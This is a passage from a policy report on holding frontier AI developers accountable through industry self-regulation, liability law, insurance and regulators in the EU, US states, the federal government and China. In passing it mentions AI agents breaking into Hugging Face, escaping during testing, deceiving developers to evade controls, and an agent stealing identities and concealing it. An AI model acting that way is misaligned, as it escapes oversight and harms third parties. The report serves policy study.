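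The system has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust it enough to admit mistakes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say precisely how many crashes the reports prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is.

AI companies fear that sharing a finding will expose them to penalties. An independent body could reduce that risk by collecting their reports and publishing them without names, as in the aviation system. This would be harder than in aviation, because a report about an unreleased model might reveal a trade secret, which a pilot's mistake rarely does. There are also so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company sent a report.

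The FAA's delegation of safety checks to aircraft makers went much worse. Good Morning America explained that, under a programme Congress required, manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying new aircraft. This saves the regulator money, and the people who design an aircraft usually know it best.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. The company added software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed both Boeing's design work and the FAA's supervision of it, according to Fox Business's *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

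The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the committee's investigation found that delegation had left the FAA unaware of some of the aircraft's features, and that FAA managers tended to side with Boeing over the agency's own experts. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but its findings largely agreed with those of federal investigators.

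The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still lost track of what it was certifying. A new AI regulator would know less about AI and would be even more tempted to rely on the developers' staff. It could let developers run the tests, but it would need enough experts of its own to repeat the important ones, and managers willing to listen to them.

### Accounting: the end of peer review

Outside accountants audit companies that sell shares to the public. Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly monitored the quality of these audits themselves, with one firm reviewing another every three years.

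Peer review was a weak check because the large firms knew each other well and expected to be reviewed in turn. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the end of 2001, weeks after Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, had gone bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. Andersen also had a reason to keep Enron happy, because it had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit.

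In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced peer review of public company audits with inspections by a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. Compulsory fees fund the board, so a firm can't cut the board's budget after a bad inspection.

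The board's inspectors have been much stricter than the firms' peers were. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. They deliberately choose many risky audits, so this figure can't be applied to all audits. It also doesn't show that audits have improved since 2002, because there are no comparable figures from the peer-review era.

Even a public overseer can be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees of the board helped staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

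The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have some of peer review's weaknesses if it answered to no government agency. It would also start without the kind of detailed, widely accepted rules that accountants had for what a company's books should contain, because AI developers are still working out what a good safety test is.

### The conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table compares the three schemes in which companies were supposed to keep one another up to standard.

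| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Accounting peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes, very strongly | Partly |
| Few members | No, about 180 | Yes, a few dozen utilities | Five dominant firms |
| Comparable measures | Yes for emissions, because of a law | Yes | Common accounting rules, but no common score for audit quality |
| Real sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs and suspension | Weak |
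| Credible regulator behind the scheme | Not for the codes | Yes | Not for routine audit quality |

Only INPO met all five conditions. Three cases are too few to prove which condition mattered most, but Responsible Care and accounting peer review both lacked real sanctions and a regulator prepared to back them up. King's own list puts direct sanctions first, then impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. Aviation's reporting system works differently because it only collects information, so protecting people who report from punishment makes it more effective.

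AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House sought promises from six companies. But a scandal at one AI company can also send customers to its rivals, whereas a nuclear accident threatened every utility. Amodei's "race to the top" even depends on recruits and customers seeing differences between companies. AI companies that hope to gain from their rivals' failures have less reason to help prevent them.

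The best argument for self-regulation by frontier developers is that there are so few of them. Six chief executives could easily meet and compare their companies' grades. But the group would be missing Chinese developers and Mistral, which have not signed the Accord, as well as future competitors that may not have been founded yet. INPO's trouble with reactor startups suggests that new companies won't automatically join a group designed by established ones.

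AI executives would also struggle to agree on grades, such as who deserved a 4, because their companies use different tests and thresholds. By contrast, Place told Gallier that all the plants his organisation monitors now report the same data, so it can compare a plant in South Africa with one in Illinois. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks is a start, but it covers only one kind of weakness.

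Neither the Forum nor the Accord has announced a penalty for a company that falls short. A developer expelled from the Forum would lose some prestige and access to some warnings, but it could keep selling its models. Stronger penalties would be hard to arrange privately, because an agreement among rivals to punish one of them could break antitrust law. The chemical industry had the same difficulty, and accounting avoided it by giving a public body the power to impose penalties.

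No federal law requires a developer to hold a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model, so an AI version of INPO would have no regulator like the NRC to turn to if a company ignored it. Setting up the industry body first and adding a regulator later may not work well either. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, a reactor startup, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

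## How liability makes companies pay for harm

The United States has no licensing system for frontier models, but people injured by a model can already sue. The Trump administration wants to rely on such lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is unclear whether developers are liable now. Legal experts say in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that existing laws may be too weak, and few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be.

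### What an injured person has to prove

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network without being told to and a patient died, the patient's family could sue the developer under one of three rules.

Under negligence, the developer pays for harm if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts reserve strict liability mostly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and they have not settled whether running a frontier model counts as one. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product.

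| Rule | What the family must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the patient a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the death | The evidence about training and testing is inside the company |
| Strict liability | The rule covers the developer's activity, and the activity caused the death | The rule covers few activities |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the death | Courts have often treated software as a service, and it is hard to say what a defect in a model is |

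Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence. A chatbot that was safe at launch may also become harmful after taking in new data, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks negligence law leaves out the most important decisions. In *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025), he compares an AI developer to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable model. A company that has to pay for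 all the harm its model causes has a financial reason to consider whether to build it.

Sometimes there may be no careless human to sue. In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not have known about the theft. The victims would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken that would have prevented it, and there may not be one.

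Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer pay in such a case. The victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any business that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For civil wrongs that depend on intent, the court would infer the same intent from the agent's behaviour as from a person's unless the developer proved otherwise, so it would not have to decide whether the model has a mind.

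Critics say strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to build it after paying for the damage it causes. This argument is less persuasive for models whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate in advance. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

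| Consideration | When it favours liability | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than the regulator | Favours liability, since developers know their models best |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm they cause | Favours regulation for catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify who harmed them and will sue | Favours regulation when attackers hide which model they used |
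| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Favours liability, except that each case may be very expensive |

Shavell thought these considerations explained existing law fairly well. Lawsuits deal with ordinary accidents, while regulators directly control many serious hazards to health and the environment. A second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both methods is generally best because neither works perfectly alone. Regulators know too little, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

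Weil puts more weight on liability, which he thinks should be the main tool of AI governance. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a legislature has to agree on that before it can set a sensible rule, whereas a court only has to deal with injuries that have happened. This helps with harms that occur often. But a catastrophe that has never happened has produced no lawsuits, so a company still has to guess how much such a catastrophe would cost it.

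### When a company cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm to society would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. The precaution is worth buying because this $500 million reduction is larger than its cost.

A company with only $20 billion to lose has less incentive to take the precaution. It would go bankrupt after a disaster, and the victims would bear the other $80 billion. The precaution cuts the company's own expected loss from $200 million to $100 million, so it would spend $300 million to save $100 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

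The table shows the result under strict liability for companies of different sizes, assuming that victims always sue and win.

| What the company can lose | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving | Worth $300 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $60 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | Just breaks even |
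| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

A negligence rule can work slightly better here. If the court counts the precaution as part of reasonable care, a company that took it pays nothing after a disaster. The precaution then saves the company its entire expected loss instead of half, so any company with more than $30 billion to lose would buy it. But the court has to know about the precaution and be willing to require it.

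The judgment-proof problem is less serious for developers valued above $1 trillion than it was when they were small startups. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company worth that much could lose the full $100 billion and survive, so it would have the same financial reason as society to buy the precaution.

But a company's valuation mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and these could disappear after a disaster. If the company's value fell from $1 trillion to $50 billion, the victims could recover at most half of their losses. The shareholders would still have had a strong reason to prevent the disaster, because they would lose almost all of their investment. High valuations may therefore do more to prevent harm than to compensate for it.

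If the disaster would instead cost $10 trillion, the same precaution would save society $50 billion but save a $1 trillion company only $5 billion. The company would still buy this precaution, but it would refuse to pay $6 billion for an equally effective one, even though that would also save society $50 billion.

Even a very rich company may expect to escape paying. Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution is worth buying only if the company thinks there is at least a 60% chance that it would have to pay for a $100 billion disaster it caused. A court could make up for a lower chance by awarding extra damages, though that makes bankruptcy more likely. Having a rival worth $2 trillion also doesn't make a developer worth $20 billion any easier to deter.

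### How a voluntary standard can decide a case

A court can use a voluntary commitment or standard to decide what reasonable care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it.

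Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. In the hospital case, the family's lawyer could show the court what the framework recommends and ask why the developer hadn't done it. The developer could not win just by showing that its rivals hadn't done it either. For example, a court could decide that a reasonable developer would have an internal audit, even though many safety frameworks leave it out.

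A standard is evidence that a court can reject, so it doesn't quite have legal force. A vague standard also gives a claimant little to use, because if it tells companies to manage their risks appropriately, almost any developer can argue that it did. The people who write a standard may therefore influence later verdicts.

If a company's promises can help claimants in court, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. But Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can also protect a careful company. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of how a company is governed can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

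The law could strengthen this reward by limiting the liability of companies that meet a safety standard. Courts make mistakes, and *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. It suggests that meeting a standard should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) likewise discusses immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more. Nobody yet knows how well today's AI standards prevent harm, so complete immunity would be a generous reward for meeting them. A reduced penalty would leave a company some reason to do better than the standard.

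### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and let a product liability claim proceed (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove that the chatbot was defective, but did not decide whether it was.

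She never had to, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. In December 2025, Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation.

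A settlement can compensate a family and worry other companies, but it doesn't establish what the law requires. A developer will learn very little from Garcia's case about whether its own chatbot's design is defective.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether AI companies are liable for false statements. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warns users about mistakes. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected a similar defence, that "users can check for themselves". The two courts applied different laws to different products, but their rulings suggest that a warning label may not protect a developer everywhere.

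None of these cases involved an agent attacking a stranger's computer, where no warning to the user would help the victim.

### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so Europeans won't have to argue that it is one, as Garcia did. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care.

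The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the patient's family in the hospital case could use them, but the hospital could not, nor could a company in Hugging Face's position. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, which may be a large part of the damage from a cyberattack.

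In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these claims by making it easier to prove that a careless company had caused harm. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025, so businesses harmed by an AI system still depend on national laws, which differ between countries.

### The American proposals of October 2026

American law has a gap for rogue agents. The main hacking law requires proof of intent, but when an agent breaks into a computer on its own, there may be no human who intended the break-in. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while "no one could be liable under current law".

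Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. The bill would amend the hacking law so that developers and operators could face lawsuits and criminal charges. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

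Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a stricter draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a narrower form of strict liability. It would apply to serious physical injuries and deaths from cyber incidents involving AI, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

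These proposals followed the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill on product liability. The table shows when a developer would have to pay under each.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | Hospital patient | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | It was negligent, broke a warranty, or sold an unreasonably dangerous product | If the family proves one of these | If it proves one of these and the bill covers its loss |
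| AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking that it should have foreseen | If the safeguards were inadequate | If the safeguards were inadequate |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care | Probably | Probably |
| Ohm's suggestion | The incident caused serious physical injury or death | Yes | No, since nobody was hurt |

The AI LEAD Act also lets a business that used the model ask to be dropped from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The developer would then pay first, and the business would stay in the case if the developer were bankrupt.

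Much of Hawley's party disagrees with his position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The administration's own argument makes that resistance harder to defend, because if lawsuits are to replace safety rules, victims need a law under which they can win.

### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can make companies pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. If an insurer charges careful developers less, a company saves money by being careful even in a year without accidents. American nuclear plants already pay lower premiums when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates them well.

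Many insurers have instead tried to avoid covering harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave harm from generative AI out of ordinary business liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell separate cover, mostly for businesses whose AI tools make mistakes or perform worse than promised. This cover is meant more for errors like a chatbot quoting a customer the wrong price than for harm like an agent attacking a hospital.

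Insurers are understandably cautious about covering rogue agents, because they set prices from past losses and these agents have hardly any history. A flaw in one popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Car insurers can pay for one driver's accident with other drivers' premiums because crashes don't happen all at once.

Limited cover also gives a developer little reward for safety. Suppose an insurer covers the first $5 billion of the $100 billion disaster. The precaution cuts the insurer's expected payout from $50 million to $25 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of about $25 million, which is too little to persuade a developer to spend $300 million on the precaution.

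If the law required companies to insure against the full $100 billion, the premium would reflect all of the expected harm. Even the company with $20 billion to lose would then save about $500 million a year by taking the precaution, as long as the insurer could check that it had done so. But no insurer is likely to sell such a policy.

Nuclear power has the same difficulty. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys its own policy, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that this helps victims get paid quickly, but the cap does not limit how much harm an accident can do. AI developers could set up a similar fund, which would also give each of them a reason to worry about the least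 careful member, as nuclear operators do.

### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Many victims will struggle to prove that a particular model harmed them. NTIA, an American government agency, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that people may not recognise that an AI system was involved. The Future of Life Institute considers it impossible for victims to prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

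Suppose 60 hospitals a year suffered a certain kind of attack before a model's release and 100 do afterwards, and nobody can tell which 40 attacks the model made possible. For each hospital, the chance that the model was responsible is 40%. If courts require each hospital to prove that the model was more likely than not a cause, every hospital loses and the developer pays nothing. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) discusses an alternative called proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 40% of each hospital's loss. The developer's total payment would then roughly match the harm the model caused, though someone would still have to estimate the 40%. Developers could make this easier by logging what their agents do.

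Courts are also slow. Garcia's settlement came almost two years after her son's death, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. The AI Frontiers article adds that judges and state legislators lack the tools to apply liability consistently. Ohm is more optimistic, and told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. A late verdict can still encourage care if companies expect it, but they can't respond to one they can't predict, so a clear statute would help more here than faster courts.

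Open-weight models are a harder case because the developer could argue that whoever removed the safeguards caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would keep the developer responsible unless the alteration was both substantial and unforeseeable, and removing safeguards is easy to foresee. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended that senators create a duty to use safeguards that people can't easily remove. Either rule might stop some companies from publishing their models' weights, even for models that would have done more good than harm. Neither rule would do much about a foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm happens.

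The most serious objection is that some harm can't be undone. A court can make a company compensate a hospital but can't bring back the patients, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts. Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay something in advance for disasters they could never pay for afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, since ordinary compensation for it would be small. But the court would have to estimate how close the agents had come to causing a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that.

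## What regulators require and can enforce

If the law allows it, a regulator can demand documents, test a model or stop a release before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually acts afterwards. Frontier developers now answer to regulators in the EU, California and China, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has also intervened, although Congress has not passed an AI safety law for it to enforce.

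### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

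The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but can expect more requests for information, because the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories.

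The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules, and since 2 August 2026 it has had three powers, which Christoph describes as a ladder:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The office can also hold talks with a company before it orders anything. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that voluntary commitment legally binding.

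So far the office has mostly stayed at the first stage of enforcement. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

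The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had attacked outside organisations, where the attacks had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine had been reported by early December.

The law may also not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. LawAI notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, and not for the models themselves. A developer could therefore argue that an agent that escaped during training was not yet part of any system. If that argument succeeded, the law would oddly require a report on a faulty hospital chatbot but not on an agent that broke into the hospital's computers.

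The AI Omnibus, a recent set of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had wanted more time partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the ComplianceHub guide.

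*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the EU's AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by stalling, but a fine imposed after ten years would concern a model that nobody still uses.

### California and New York

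California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

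The duty to follow the framework matters most, because it gives legal force to documents that used to be only promises. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pause pledge, but it would have broken this law if it had kept the pledge on its website and quietly ignored it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

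The definition of an incident is narrow. If an agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's network, and a patient died, the developer would have to report it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same revenue threshold, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature first voted for.

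Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Both laws mainly produce information that someone then has to read and act on.

### The federal order and the letter to Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order contains no penalty, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

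Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

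The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and ended the export controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

The department's legal authority was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The court may never settle the question, because the controls have ended.

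### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. He used the term in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, and made the case at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps choose who gets it early, and influences when the public gets it. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, so the argument doesn't come only from the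 president's opponents.

Companies will probably treat a government request as an instruction, even though the order expressly disclaims licensing, only Anthropic received such a letter, and it got its models back in 18 days. They have seen a rival lose two products, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global (2026)).

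Conner is right about the effect, but this arrangement lacks the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that come with a normal licence. The administration finished the framework in August and did not publish it. In Bovens's terms, the companies now have a forum that can question them and impose consequences, but outsiders cannot judge whether the forum is doing its job.

Anthropic made a similar complaint in June. It said publicly that government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but that it should do so under a statute and through a transparent, fair and clear process grounded in technical facts.

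### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

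Supporters want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a similar proposal from OpenAI, in which Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then stop states from adding their own. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into "a federal ceiling".

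On paper, the federal penalty would be much tougher than California's, since a month-long violation could cost $30 million instead of $1 million. Carson is more concerned that if a new danger appeared in the second year and Congress was deadlocked, no state could respond with a rule on development.

In July the same representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent audits, incident reports and duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

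Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A proposed House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

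### "Primary responsibility" in China

Chinese rules assign companies *zhuti zeren*, usually translated as "primary responsibility". *Zhuti* means the main party or entity, so the phrase places the duty on the company itself, without giving it the authority to decide whether it has done enough.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to review how their algorithms work, carry out ethics reviews, protect data, screen what users post, prepare for emergencies and employ enough specialists. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also assess the security of those services and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Inspectors can examine services, and companies must keep records and cooperate.

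In 2023 China extended its assessment and filing requirements to chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public. In practice, developers wait for the regulator to accept their filing before launching, so the filing works much like a licence. Fines under the 2022 rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can suspend a service. China also added AI to its main cybersecurity law from January 2026, according to the newsletter techieray.

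As in the IAEA's nuclear principles, the company has the first duty to prevent harm and the state judges the result. But in China the regulator is not independent of the ruling party, and much of what it checks is political. For example, China's 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during testing, and the EU's rules might not either.

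### What limits a regulator

The most common doubt about regulators is whether they understand the technology. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand supervision to at least 160 people by 2030. The shortage of staff is a weakness, but it is cheap to fix. If each person cost €150,000 a year, 160 people would cost €24 million a year, which a small fee on the companies could cover. The regulator can also hire outside experts, though the certification of the 737 MAX showed why it needs enough experts on its own staff.

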